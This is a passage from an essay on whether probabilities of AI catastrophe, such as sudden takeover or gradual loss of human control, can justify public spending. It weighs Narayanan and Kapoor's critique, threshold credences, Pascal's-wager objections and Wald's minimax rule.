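These threshold calculations require a credence in S, and some critics think no usable figure exists. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) examines three ways to justify such a figure. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but no past event is similar enough to extinction from AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but no comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, and people's estimates vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

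If those were credences in S, they would fall on either side of the 2% threshold, so the experts would support keeping trained staff and the superforecasters would oppose it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also showed why a good track record can't establish who is right. They imagined two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. That forecaster exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the other forecaster would score better.

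They object to governments using forecasts to justify restrictions, because a government owes an explanation to the people whose freedom it restricts, and a guess doesn't provide one. They don't object to forecasting as research or as help for private decisions. They recommend policies that would be "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible".

That rule is too strict. It would exclude a fire extinguisher, which is a waste of money if there is no risk of fire, and any measure against S that had no other benefit, however likely S became. Refusing to name a probability doesn't avoid the problem, because a government that turns down a measure with a 2% threshold is acting as though the risk were lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but left the argument for a later essay. One reader commented that uncertainty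 "cuts both ways".

Another commenter noted that if people would certainly deflect an approaching asteroid, the chance of an impact is close to zero, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection. A decision about a measure therefore requires the probability of disaster without it. Believers in M can easily use the wrong probability. Someone who is confident that institutions will correct the harm because he expects them to keep trained staff can't use that confidence as an argument against paying for the staff.

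Governments could partly meet the demand for an explanation by publishing the threshold for acting instead of a probability. A minister could say that keeping trained staff is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the chance of losing control is above 2%, and show the calculation. Citizens could then dispute the cost, the loss or the effectiveness of the measure. Someone who puts that chance anywhere from 2% to 30% wouldn't need a more exact figure, because the measure at least breaks even across that range. They would need one to judge the ban, because its threshold is 25%.

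Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is strongest against estimates of the risk of extinction from a sudden takeover. Slow failure has some precedents, such as the oil states, although people disagree about which ones to use. Its early stages also include changes in the labour market, and Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of these changes could be useful for policy.

### Could any catastrophe claim demand resources?

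If a credence of 2% is enough to justify spending money, people could invent untestable catastrophes and demand money to prevent each one. Claiming a larger loss makes this easier. If the loss is 100,000 units instead of 100, the threshold falls from 2% to 0.002%, and nobody can show that a credence in an untestable claim should be lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God, however unlikely it is that God exists.

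The formula justifies a measure only if the measure reduces the risk. Suppose someone warns that a future AI will punish every country that audits AI systems. Someone else could equally say that it will punish every country that doesn't. With no evidence for either claim, they cancel out and give no reason to act. S differs because it includes a mechanism. Trained staff would make it easier to take work back from AI, and it is hard to think of an equally plausible way they would make it harder.

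If the catastrophes are mutually exclusive, at most 49 of them can each have a probability above 2%. If several could happen together, this limit doesn't apply, but the measures against them still compete for money. A government with 10 units to spend and 40 measures that cost 1 unit each should choose the 10 with the largest expected benefits.

Critics often say that work on speculative AI risks takes money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Swoboda and colleagues found that supporters of this "distraction argument" hadn't established some of the causal links it needs. For example, even if talk of existential risk did increase investment in AI, some of that money could go towards solving current problems. The conflict is probably smaller for slow failure than for sudden takeover, since some safeguards against slow failure also help people now. A welfare office that can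 reverse a computer's decision, for instance, can help someone whose claim the computer wrongly refused this year.

None of this fully solves the problem of inflated stakes. The statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss, makes the problem worse. Keeping trained staff reduces the expected loss from 100 units to 51 if S is true, and adds only 1 unit of loss if S is false. Someone following the rule would therefore keep trained staff even if their credence in S were one in a billion. Jeffrey objected that people who follow the rule behave as if nature were trying to hurt them. He accepted that extreme caution is sometimes right, but said we lack an account of when.

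A practical safeguard is to require some evidence or a tested mechanism as a reason to think the probability is above the threshold, instead of requiring critics to prove that it is below. This is a rule for spending public money and doesn't follow from Bayes' theorem. The evidence from oil states and junior hiring gives S a reasonable claim to pass a 2% threshold. To pass a 25% threshold, its defenders would also need evidence against M.
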